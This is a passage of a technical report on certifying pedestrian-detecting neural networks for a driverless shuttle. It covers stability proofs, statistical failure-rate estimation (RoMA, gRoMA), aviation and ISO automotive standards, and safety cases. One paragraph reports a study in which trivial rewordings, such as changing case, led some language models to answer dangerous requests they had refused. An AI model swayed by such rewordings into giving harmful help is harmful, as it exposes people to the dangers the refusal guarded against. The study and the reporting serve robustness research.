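The first edition will also leave out the most dangerous uses. Aviation software has an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA also intends to exclude A and B at first. A failure of pedestrian detection in a shuttle without a safety driver could kill someone, so that use would probably fall in an excluded level. Hamburg's authority could adopt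 aviation's procedures, but it would find no agreement there on how much stability is enough.

### The detector that never finds anyone

A detector that always reports "no pedestrian" satisfies the stability formula for every image and every ε, and a verifier would confirm this almost instantly. A shuttle that relied on it would never brake for a pedestrian. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) calls such a model "perfectly robust yet useless".

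Kwiatkowska and Zhang's stricter formula requires every image in the neighbourhood to receive the correct label, so it excludes this useless detector, but only if the test set includes images of people. On images of an empty road, the detector still passes. The proof therefore depends on a good sample of labelled images, which Nessler and colleagues also require for measuring accuracy.

Stability can also be harmful when ε is too large. At dusk, the pixels of a pedestrian in dark clothes might differ from the road behind by at most eight brightness levels. If a certificate requires the same answer for all changes of up to eight levels, the neighbourhood of that image includes a picture of the empty road. A certified network would therefore either miss the pedestrian or report one on the empty road. The safe choice of ε depends on how faint a pedestrian can be, which a verifier cannot determine.

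### A theorem about accurate but unstable networks

A further objection is that training may not be able to produce accurate and stable networks in the first place. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, proved that for certain tasks, every network of a given size is either inaccurate or unstable, even though an accurate and stable network of another size exists. The theorem has several conditions:

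- The task is to sort points into two classes. Each point has at least two coordinates between 0 and 1. The theorem covers infinitely many such tasks, but not all of them.
- For each task and each ε, the data come independently at random from one of a family of probability distributions that the mathematicians constructed for the purpose.
- The network uses ReLU neurons and has at least one hidden layer. Its architecture, meaning its number of layers and of neurons in each, is fixed in advance and does not grow with the data.
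- There are enough data points for the size of the network. With *r* training points, *s* validation points and *N*₁ to *N*ₗ₋₁ neurons in the hidden layers, the condition is

*r* + *s* ≥ *C* × max{*p*⁻³, *q*^(3/2) × [(*N*₁ + 1) × … × (*N*ₗ₋₁ + 1)]^(3/2)}.

*C* is a fixed positive constant, *p* is the probability that the result fails to hold, and *q* is the number of unstable points.

Under these conditions, three things are true with a probability above 1 − *p*. Some network of the chosen size classifies all the training and validation points correctly. Every network of that size has a single perturbation, smaller than ε and affecting at most two coordinates, that causes a wrong output at *q* or more of these points. If ε is small enough, a network with different dimensions is correct at all the points and throughout their neighbourhoods.

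The proof also suggests that this happens because the successful network relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but that a tiny change can destroy. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that neither more data nor adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed examples) will help. In their setting, anything that makes a network of fixed size more stable also makes it less accurate.

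The shuttle's network could still be stable. Street images may not resemble the constructed distributions, and the theorem requires a very large data set when the network is deep. For a network shaped like those in ACAS Xu, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the product in the formula is 51⁶ even for a single unstable point, and raising it to the power 3/2 gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁵. The theorem does not specify *C*, but unless *C* is tiny, no real data set is that large. The result rules out a general guarantee that training a fixed architecture will produce accurate and stable networks, but a verifier must still check whether a particular network is stable at a particular image.

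In their 2023 paper, Bastounis and colleagues showed for another constructed family of distributions that one network can be stable and another unstable even when they have the same architecture, classify all the data correctly and have almost identical weights. The unstable network can fail near almost half the data points. Training based only on errors on the data cannot favor the stable network. The researchers are more hopeful about adversarial training, which might distinguish the two, although checking enough perturbations could require an overwhelming amount of computation when the inputs have many dimensions.

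### Training for proof and combining the measures

Certified training addresses this weakness. At every training step, the developer calculates bounds like those in the toy example and penalises the network if its worst case falls on the wrong side of the decision boundary, as well as for errors on the data. In the toy network with ε = 0.2, training would adjust the weights to push the lower bound of −0.2 above zero while keeping the ordinary answers correct. The finished network is easier to verify because its bounds are tighter.

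The gains so far are modest. Ducoffe tried certified training on five problematic outputs of the aircraft-stress network, training a separate network for each. The success rate of attacks fell by 5 to 10 percent compared with earlier models. Ducoffe also distinguishes networks that are "stable but not accurate" from the goal, since training too hard for stability pushes a network towards giving the same answer whatever the input.

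An authority can guard against this by certifying accuracy and stability together. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 independent images of people from the shuttle's domain, and the network finds the person in 9,900. For 7,000 of those, a verifier proves that no permitted perturbation makes the network miss the person. Ordinary recall is then 99 percent, and what we might call certified recall is 70 percent. The other 2,900 include some images with a known counterexample and some on which the verifier reached no conclusion, so the true share of people the network finds under every permitted perturbation could be higher than 70 percent. The useless detector would score zero on both measures. A separate test on empty roads would catch a network with the opposite fault of always reporting a person.

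Certified recall also partly addresses another objection from the 2023 paper. Bastounis and colleagues showed that a network can be provably stable on all the available data and still be unstable at the next data point, so a certificate for known images doesn't guarantee stability on any individual new image. But if the 10,000 images are a random sample, the usual 95 percent interval for certified recall is about 69 to 71 percent, and it applies to new images from the same domain. This estimate combines a proof about the perturbations around each tested image with a statistical inference about untested images. Neither covers a perturbation that the maker left out of the specification, such as a sticker on the camera lens when the proof allowed only small changes in brightness.

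## The case for certifying a bounded failure rate

A stability proof fails if a single permitted perturbation changes the network's answer, however rarely that perturbation occurs on a real street. Aviation regulators accept that parts fail and limit how often they do. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose the same approach for AI. An authority would set a maximum failure probability, and a statistical test would show whether the network stays below it.

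Levy works in computer science and Perl in law, both at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Their proposal is motivated in part by *Beyond Benchmarks*, which Perl co-wrote. For that paper, Stanovsky and colleagues gave 11 language models 160 dangerous requests, each worded 20 ways. Changes as small as a switch from lower to upper case led some models to answer requests they had otherwise refused. For most models the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between wordings, and for one by 20. Stanovsky and colleagues saw "no reliable way to quantify or bound that risk". A year later, Levy and Perl proposed to bound it by sampling such variations at random and estimating how often the network fails.

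### Setting the limit before the test

In the first stage, the authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, which is the highest rate of failure it will tolerate. It also sets the perturbation domain, ε, which is the range of input changes under which the network must keep working, such as a certain amount of glare. In the second stage, a tester calculates an upper bound on the network's failure probability. The network passes only if this bound is no higher than δ.

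Levy and Perl separate the stages because measurement cannot determine how many failures a society should accept. They compare δ to a speed limit. Authorities know that people who obey the limit can still crash, but they accept those crashes in return for mobility. A maker who could choose δ after seeing the results could pick a value that its network meets. Levy and Perl want public deliberation to settle δ, and regulators and developers to work out ε together from the system's operating conditions.

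Publishing both values in advance lets another tester repeat the test and confirm or refute the certificate. Unlike most stability proofs, the test doesn't require access to the network's weights, so an authority could also repeat it after every software update. Levy and Perl offer the result as the quantitative evidence that Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act call for but do not specify.

### Aviation's one in a billion

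Their model is aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, dividing that limit equally among them gives each a maximum rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

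The limit therefore applies to a dangerous condition of the whole aircraft. Engineers who follow the FAA's system safety circular, *AC 25.1309-1B*, calculate the average probability of such a condition per flight hour. Individual parts can fail more often if the aircraft can tolerate the failure. Jet engines occasionally fail, as Levy and Katz (2021) point out in *RoMA*, and makers use the average time between engine failures in a safety analysis of the complete system. Levy and Katz wanted to supply a similar figure for neural networks. Levy and Perl go further in their main example and apply the 10⁻⁹ limit directly to a network.

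The analogy is weakest for software. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explain that safety-critical software has to be so good that nobody expects to see it fail in service. Counting failures therefore cannot show whether a software standard works. Authorities instead rely on confidence that developers who follow the standard leave no faults in the software. To support numerical limits, Levy and Perl cite the excellent record of software developed under DO-178, but that record comes from a strict development process, not from tests that measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

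### RoMA, step by step

Levy and Perl's measuring tool is Levy and Katz's method, Robustness Measurement and Assessment (RoMA). It estimates the probability of failure around one image from a modest sample:

1. The tester perturbs the image at random, typically 1,000 times, without changing any input value by more than ε.
2. The network processes each version, and the tester records the highest confidence it gives to any wrong class. For a picture of a pedestrian, this might be 0.3 for "empty road".
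3. The Anderson-Darling test, which is especially sensitive to extreme values, checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. If they do not, the tester applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score *x* with (*x*^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln *x* if λ is zero. Software chooses the λ that brings the scores closest to a bell curve. If the transformed scores also fail the test, RoMA gives no result.
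5. The tester calculates the mean and standard deviation. The share of the bell curve above a chosen confidence threshold, such as 0.6, is the estimated failure probability.

Levy and Katz applied this to 10,000 perturbed versions of one photograph. The scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, so the threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. About 4 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, which gives a robustness score of about 96 percent.

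A second photograph needed the transformation, with λ = 0.534. The transformed scores had a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The threshold becomes (0.6^0.534 − 1)/0.534 ≈ −0.45, which is about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. Roughly one perturbed image in 10,000 should exceed it. A tester who counted failures in 1,000 images would probably see none, but the bell curve still allows an estimate of the failure rate.

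The network scored 96 percent even though it must have misclassified about half of the perturbed images. Confidence scores add up to 1, so the network chooses any wrong class with a confidence above 0.5, and the mean confidence in the wrong class was 0.499. RoMA did not count most of these errors because the wrong class had a confidence below 0.6. Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system would warn its operator when its confidence is that low. Without a safety driver, the Hamburg shuttle would have nobody on board to warn, so its maker would have to show what the vehicle does when the network is 55 percent sure that the road is empty.

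Raising the confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 would cut the estimated failure probability for the same photograph from 4 percent to about 0.03 percent, with no change in the network. An authority would therefore have to fix the confidence threshold as well as the acceptable failure probability. Levy and Perl obscure this by using δ for both.

Levy and Katz ran RoMA on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Only 1,282 images produced normally distributed scores without the transformation, but with it RoMA gave a result for about 90 percent of the images. The average failure probability ranged from 0.61 percent for trucks to 2.89 percent for cats. Levy and Katz suggest that authorities could set different limits for different classes, such as a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs.

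### From one image to a whole class

RoMA's result applies to a single image. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extended the method to a class such as "pedestrian". The tester draws random images of that class, discards those that the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the scores. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the average is likely to be from the true value. For *n* independent scores that lie between *a* and *b*,

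P(true failure rate ≥ measured rate + *t*) ≤ exp(−2*nt*²/(*b* − *a*)²).

Levy and colleagues tested 100 images per class on a network with an accuracy of 93.7 percent. Robustness ranged from 99.52 percent for cats and ships to 99.91 percent for airplanes, for which they used only pictures of one type of Airbus. They allowed an error of 5 percentage points in each estimate and calculated that the chance of a larger error was below 0.16 percent for every class. The guarantee for ships therefore allows a failure rate of nearly 5.5 percent.

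Even that guarantee depends on Levy and colleagues' assumption that all robustness scores lie within five standard deviations of the mean. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that are certain to hold, and a standard deviation estimated from the sample cannot provide them. Scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and with that range the formula gives exp(−0.5), or a 61 percent chance of a larger error, which is much higher than their figure. With the same range, a margin of 0.05 at 99 percent confidence takes about 920 images, and a margin of 10⁻⁹ would take more than 2 × 10¹⁸.

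### How close RoMA comes to exact counts

Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates for the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks differed from exact values by less than 1 percent and took under 16 minutes instead of hours to compute. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), the study they cite, supports a narrower claim.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents the method that produces the exact values. A verifier checks whether any inputs in a region lead to failures and whether any lead to correct outputs. If the region has both, the method splits it in half and checks each half. Once every region is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, adding up the unsafe regions' shares of the input space gives the exact failure rate.

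This worked for only six artificial networks, each with 64 hidden neurons. Their failure rates ranged from 10.6 to 95.3 percent, and RoMA's estimates were all within 1 percentage point of the exact rates. RoMA took about 8 minutes per network, while the exact count took between 4 and 62 minutes and was faster than RoMA on two of the six. On all five ACAS Xu networks, the exact count reached the 24-hour limit without a result. RoMA took 10 to 16 minutes on those networks, but there were no exact values to compare with its estimates.

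Marzari and colleagues provide some independent support. For the same five ACAS Xu networks, they calculated ranges that contain the true failure rate with at least 99 percent confidence, taking about four hours per network. RoMA's estimates, between 0.8 and 2.8 percent, all fall within these ranges, but the ranges are 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide, so they are only a rough check on the estimates.

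These comparisons show that RoMA gives good estimates of common failures. An error of 1 percentage point hardly matters if a network fails half the time, but it is ten million times as large as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

### The emergency-braking case

Levy and Perl illustrate the whole procedure with the camera network of an automatic emergency brake. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour and divide it among three conditions that could make the network miss a pedestrian:

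- Glare from the sun or from headlights is frequent but brief.
- Scratches or other lens damage are rarer but more likely to cause a failure when they occur.
- Electronic noise from an ageing sensor is always present.

The total risk is a weighted sum,

*P*(total) ≈ Σ ωᵢ × *P*(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ,

where εᵢ is one of the conditions and the exposure weight ωᵢ is the estimated frequency with which the vehicle encounters it. Levy and Perl give noise a weight of 1 and leave the other weights open. Suppose glare affects 5 percent of operating time and lens damage 1 percent, and the authority gives each condition a third of the total:

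| Condition | Exposure weight | Highest acceptable failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Glare | 0.05 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Lens damage | 0.01 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sensor noise | 1 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Lens damage gets the loosest limit because it is the rarest condition. The tester would then run gRoMA on images of pedestrians with each condition simulated, and compare the upper bounds with these limits. If the network failed only at certain angles of glare, the maker could retrain it on those and apply again. The sum needs another term for combinations, because glare on a scratched lens might hide a pedestrian whom the network would find with either problem alone.

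The case is a proof of concept. Levy and Perl did not test a braking network or measure a failure rate, and they leave certifying a real system to future work. They write that the case validates the method's statistical properties under realistic industrial conditions, but it cannot do that without data.

### People the network already misses

gRoMA discards misclassified images, so the certificate does not cover the people a network misses in undisturbed images. Suppose the shuttle's network misses 100 people in 10,000 such images. The tester would set those 100 aside and perturb the other 9,900. Even if no perturbation caused a failure, the network would still miss one person in a hundred. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, the network misclassified 6.3 percent of its test images, yet every class scored above 99.5 percent.

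An authority could correct this by adding ordinary misses to the total, since certified recall counts them too. But those misses would then dominate the total, and a network with 99 percent recall would far exceed a limit of 10⁻⁹ per image.

### Failures per image and failures per hour

Rushby notes in *Aircraft Software Certification* that engineers describe software reliability either as a probability of failure on demand or as a failure rate, for example per hour. RoMA measures a probability per perturbed image, but Levy and Perl compare it with a limit per operating hour without converting one into the other. Their exposure weights do not make this conversion, because if a weight is a share of operating time, the weighted sum is still a probability per image.

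The hourly failure rate can vary greatly depending on what counts as a chance to fail. Suppose the shuttle's network has a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per image. The camera takes 36,000 images an hour, so if every image counts as a separate chance to fail, the rate is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 36,000 times the limit. Now suppose that only emergencies count, that the shuttle has to brake for someone once every 100 hours, and that the network misses the person in either all the images of an emergency or none. The rate is then 10⁻¹¹ per hour, a hundredth of the limit.

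Counting a missed person in any image as a failure is too strict, because the shuttle can miss someone in several consecutive images and still stop in time. Counting only emergencies requires knowing how misses cluster. RoMA perturbs each image separately, so it cannot show whether a scratched lens would hide the same person in 15 images in a row. A valid conversion would need data on how often people step in front of the shuttle, how long misses last and how well the shuttle brakes.

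### The far end of the bell curve

On a bell curve, the probability of a score more than six standard deviations above the mean is 10⁻⁹. The highest of 1,000 scores is usually little more than three standard deviations above the mean. The Anderson-Darling test can check for normality only where there are data, and even there it may detect only clear departures. Passing it therefore doesn't show that the scores follow the curve as far as six standard deviations.

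If one permitted perturbation in 100,000 makes the network miss a pedestrian, a sample of 1,000 will contain no such perturbation 99 percent of the time. If the other scores fit a bell curve, RoMA could then report a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ when the true value is 10⁻⁵. Levy and Perl warn that sampling may overlook a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system.

Sometimes the scores are not normally distributed. Levy, Ashrov and Katz replaced single characters in sentences to imitate typing errors and had two versions of a language model judge whether each sentence was positive or negative. The scores failed the normality test even after the Box-Cox transformation. The robustness estimates, 94.44 and 93.94 percent, were close to the exact values of 94.61 and 93.84 percent, which the researchers found by trying every possible replacement. But more than one altered sentence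 in 20 caused a failure, so a tester could have counted failures directly. Levy and Perl accept that there can be no formal guarantee without normality, even when the estimates are accurate.

The paper proposes two fallbacks for scores that are not normally distributed. The first is to narrow ε until they are, and list the rest as uncertified. If the shuttle's scores failed the test for low sun, its certificate might cover only glare from higher angles. A monitor in the vehicle would then have to recognise low sun and trigger a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. The drawback is that the certificate would cover only conditions where the statistical method works, and pedestrians also cross the street at sunset. The second fallback is an exhaustive count, which needs no assumption about the distribution but is impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons.

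Other methods do not rely on a bell curve. Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of 10⁻⁹. An expert normally has to define the steps. *SCARCE* (2026) describes a way to learn them from data, but each step then depends on the same samples used to estimate its probability. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) models only the errors above a high threshold and reports reliable estimates from small test sets. It suggests financial risk management as an application. Nobody has yet shown that either method can certify a pedestrian detector to 10⁻⁹.

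Levy and Perl list further limits. Their certificate assumes random perturbations, so it does not cover deliberate attacks, and it no longer holds if conditions move outside ε. Hoeffding's inequality gives such conservative bounds that the method may reject networks that are safe enough. RoMA and gRoMA are academic tools without the decades of use behind DO-178. Better statistics could ease some of these problems but could not fix a badly chosen ε, which Levy and Perl warn could lead to certifying compliance with a flawed measure. The braking case covers glare, lens damage and sensor noise, but its sum leaves out the risk that a child steps out from behind a parked van.

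## The case for starting from harm: hazard analysis and the safety case

A child who steps out from behind a parked van is in danger even if the shuttle's network has perfect recall, because the camera cannot see through the van. No test of the network alone would reveal this danger. Engineers who start from harm first list the ways the whole vehicle could injure someone. They rate each one and then work out what every component must achieve. They use accuracy and stability as evidence for particular claims about the vehicle.

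*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that a system can meet its specification and still hurt people. An automated car that must get into the right lane before a turn, for example, could meet that requirement by cutting across traffic. Khlaaf therefore adds a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force someone driving at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers find such requirements by asking who might get hurt.

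System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is one method of hazard analysis. Analysts take each action the system controls and consider how it could be unsafe. An automated shuttle, for example, might fail to brake when it should, brake when nobody is there, brake too late or release the brakes too soon. Older methods trace the effects of a broken part. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) consider those methods insufficient for automated driving, where harm can come from interactions between parts that are all working.

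### Rating a missed pedestrian

Car makers usually rate hazards by the procedure in ISO 26262, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) sets out. Analysts give each hazardous event three ratings. A sample analysis from the engineering software project Sphinx-Needs lists the classes:

| Rating | Classes |
|---|---|
| Severity | S0 no injuries; S1 light or moderate; S2 severe, survival probable; S3 survival uncertain, or fatal |
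| Exposure | E0 incredible; E1 very low; E2 low; E3 medium; E4 high probability |
| Controllability | C0 controllable in general; C1 simply; C2 normally; C3 difficult or impossible to control |

Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, not how often the fault occurs. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights going out at night, for which analysts estimate how much of its operating time the vehicle spends driving in the dark.

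The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. The standard uses a table for this, but if no rating is zero, adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

Now suppose the shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian. A vehicle of that size can kill someone at 30 km/h, so the severity is S3. People cross the street all day, so the exposure is E4. Nobody on board can brake, so the controllability is C3. The total is 10, and the hazard gets level D. Other versions of the service get other levels:

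| Version of the service | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No driver, 30 km/h | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Safety driver on board, 30 km/h | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| No driver, 20 km/h, if analysts judge survival probable | S2 | E4 | C3 | C |
| No driver, 30 km/h, on a road where people rarely cross | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |

Each rating is a judgement, and changing one by a single class moves the result by one level. Analysts who trusted the safety driver a little more would choose C1 and arrive at level B.

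The level determines how rigorous the engineering has to be, but it doesn't specify how many pedestrians the shuttle may fail to detect. ISO 26262 does give targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour for level D. Those targets don't cover a network's failure to detect someone, which comes from its design or training and can be removed only by changing one of them.

### Controllability without a driver

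Controllability ratings depend on whether a driver can intervene, so ratings made for a car with a driver can make a detector look adequate for a driverless vehicle it was never meant for. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator and published its complete safety documentation. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can brake. They rated braking when no pedestrian is there as severe and almost uncontrollable, because the driver cannot counteract it. If the Hamburg shuttle used the same detector without a driver, the controllability rating for a missed pedestrian would no longer hold, nor would any requirement that depended on it.

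Whether anyone else can take the driver's place depends partly on how controllability is defined. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) describes it as the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. The standard's own definition is broader. According to FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, it refers to the "persons involved", who can include passengers and people near the vehicle.

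A pedestrian could therefore count, but has very little control. At 30 km/h the shuttle covers 15 metres in 1.8 seconds. In that time the person would have to see it, realise that it isn't going to brake and get out of the way. A child or a wheelchair user may not manage this. Giving the maker credit for people's ability to jump aside would also lower the required level of engineering. Rating every such hazard C3 would be more cautious, but controllability would then no longer help to distinguish one hazard from another.

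Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, propose to replace the driver's reaction with two measurable properties. One is transferability, the vehicle's ability to hand over to a backup system and reach a safe state before a fault can cause harm. Its classes run from T0, a seamless handover, to T3, no workable backup. Makers would assign the class from the lower confidence bound on the backup's success rate, and would state the road conditions and type of fault in each test. They would also compare the class claimed for the design with the class the tests support. A backup that pulls the vehicle over, for example, is less useful on a street where parked cars block the kerb.

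Predictability is how well other people can anticipate what the vehicle will do. It has four components:

- whether the vehicle moves as people would expect in that situation
- whether its intention becomes clear before others have to decide what to do
- whether its signals match its movements
- whether it brakes hard or swerves for no visible reason

The worst of the four determines the class, from P0 to P3. The combined controllability class is

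*C* = min(3, *T* + Δ),

where *T* is the number of the transferability class and Δ is a penalty of 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. If the shuttle's backup is in class T1 but people at the crossing often cannot tell whether it will yield (P2), the result is C2. With S3 and E4, that corresponds to level C instead of D. Shinde and colleagues want makers to report this value as supporting evidence beside the official rating. They call the formula an illustration, and nobody has yet calibrated it against accidents.

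The proposal works best for faults that the vehicle detects, such as a frozen camera image, which can trigger the backup. When a network overlooks a person, the vehicle detects no fault, so no handover begins. Good transferability is therefore weak grounds for rating a missed pedestrian below C3, which remains the safer choice.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions but not what it calls nominal performance. If the camera and the network both work as designed and still overlook someone in a carnival costume, no malfunction has occurred. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, such as no instructions for handling an uncommon road sign, or a limit on performance, such as a sensor's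 range.

An insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour only when a triggering condition activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle and brakes hard on a highway. The insufficiency is poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle on that occasion. Even then, the braking injures someone only if, say, another car is close behind.

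Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, apply this to a pedestrian between parked cars:

1. The dangerous behaviour is following the lane too fast to stop in time.
2. The insufficiency is that the specification does not mention hidden areas from which people can emerge.
3. The triggering condition is a person in such an area.
4. The vehicle therefore needs a new ability, responding to road users it cannot yet see.
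5. If trained networks handle perception and decisions, the training data must include labelled hidden areas.

The analysis starts with an injury and derives from it a requirement for a data set. A developer who started with the data set would have had no particular reason to label the space behind a van.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. Engineers make the known unsafe ones safer by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle operates. They look for unknown ones through simulation, track tests and long drives on public roads. Once an analyst thinks of the child behind the van, that scenario is known, and it becomes safe if the shuttle slows down enough.

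ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion but leaves the maker to choose it. One of ISO's examples is a rate of "one accident per X km" derived from traffic statistics, with no value given for X. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for the remaining unknown triggering conditions, which a complex system will always have. They want vehicles that can also cope with events nobody foresaw. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, which a separate cybersecurity standard covers.

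### Standards for AI and for the whole vehicle

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts the two older standards to AI components. It addresses errors in a network's output as well as faults in the hardware that runs it. Makers must derive safety requirements for the AI from those for the vehicle, manage data sets from design to maintenance, test the AI and analyse its errors, and keep checking it in operation. They must also write an assurance argument for why these measures make the AI safe enough, and re-examine that argument periodically after release.

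ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly, so each project needs its own safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves hazard analysis to other standards. If the vehicle-level analysis missed a hazard, a maker could follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still produce a safety argument that omits it.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the complete automated driving system. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, it gives guidance on design, testing and the period after release for vehicles at levels 3 and 4. At level 3 a person must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system needs no human backup within its ODD. The document applies to cars, buses and trucks. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published, such as a shuttle project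 begun in 2023.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. Shinde and colleagues describe it as non-prescriptive, since it does not tell makers which design or test method to use. The maker states safety goals, argues that the vehicle meets them and provides evidence. UL 4600 lists many topics for the case to cover, and makers have to justify many of the omissions. The lists help makers notice topics they might have missed. The standard also calls for independent assessment.

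| Document | Binding in itself? | Does it set a number? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No | Only for hardware failures |
| ISO 21448 | No | No, the maker sets the criterion |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | No general limit |
| ISO/TS 5083 | No | No general limit |
| UL 4600 | No | No pass mark |

These documents still have some legal weight. Nolte and colleagues note that makers are typically expected to follow the state of the art under product laws, so a maker who ignores a relevant standard needs a good explanation. Any duty to submit a safety case comes from vehicle approval rules.

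### A small safety case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case has three main parts: a claim about what is supposed to be true, evidence for the claim, and an argument for why the evidence is enough. Makers usually break the top claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test. Many draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation.

For trained networks, researchers at the University of York developed a procedure called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages, covering scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and installation in the vehicle. Each stage ends with its own argument. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS for their simulated emergency brake and produced the 34 documents and other items it prescribes. The safety case was large even though the brake had to deal with at most one pedestrian, on a rural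 road without other traffic, in clear daylight.

Borg and colleagues started from the two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking, and derived requirements for the detector. It must miss no more than 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99 percent of sequences of five consecutive images, taken at ten per second, it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. Unlike overall recall, this requirement limits consecutive misses. A third requirement, 93 percent accuracy within 80 metres, came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked that it worked in their simulation, but did not derive it from a limit on injuries.

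A small safety case for the Hamburg shuttle could start from this top claim: on the approved street, in daylight and at up to 30 km/h, the detector finds people early enough, and reports ghosts rarely enough, for the shuttle to meet its acceptance criterion. The sub-claims might be:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector's requirements follow from the hazards | Hazard analysis; a braking calculation showing that the detector must find a person 15 metres ahead by the tenth image |
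| The test data represent the street | Instructions for random sampling; counts of children, wheelchair users and partly hidden people |
| The detector finds people in time | Recall with a confidence interval; the share of recorded encounters that begin with more than nine misses |
| Ordinary disturbances do not hide people | Stability proofs for small changes in brightness; estimated failure rates for glare and a dirty lens |
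| Ghosts are rare | False detections per hour of driving on a clear road |
| The installed detector behaves like the tested one | Repeat tests on the shuttle's computer; track tests with dummies |

A recall of 99 percent is now part of the evidence for one row. It is not evidence for the first row, and it is weak evidence if the claim in the second row is false.

The braking calculation implicitly assumes that people come into view at least 15 metres ahead, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Between parked cars, a child may appear at 5 metres. The shuttle needs about 7 metres to stop from 30 km/h, so it would hit the child at about 16 km/h even if the detector reacted instantly. At 20 km/h it needs only 3.1 metres, so the detector could miss the child in three images and the shuttle would still stop just in time. The planner must therefore slow the shuttle beside parked cars,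 since no improvement to the detector could prevent the collision at 30 km/h.

Borg and colleagues' safety case has a similar weakness. Their detector is only required to recognise people who are upright, so it could pass every test and still miss someone who has fallen in the road, and the car could drive over them.

### Conflicting definitions

Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz and MAN, complain that the documents define AI systems differently. ISO/PAS 8800 covers models that human knowledge does not completely define, which includes trained networks but excludes a planner that follows fixed rules. The EU AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. Nolte and colleagues think this could include any sufficiently complex set of rules, although the Act's recitals exclude systems that run only on rules defined by people. The shuttle's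 maker may therefore have to argue about whether its planner counts as AI before it knows which documents apply.

"Safety" has several meanings too. ISO 26262 covers physical harm, whereas broader definitions include damage to other things people value. Nolte and colleagues mention vehicles that deal badly with emergency responders. If the shuttle blocks an ambulance, the patient may die even though the shuttle hits nobody. Analysts who list only collisions would miss this. Khlaaf adds that some AI researchers use "safety" to mean that a system does what people intend, which is different from whether it injures anyone.

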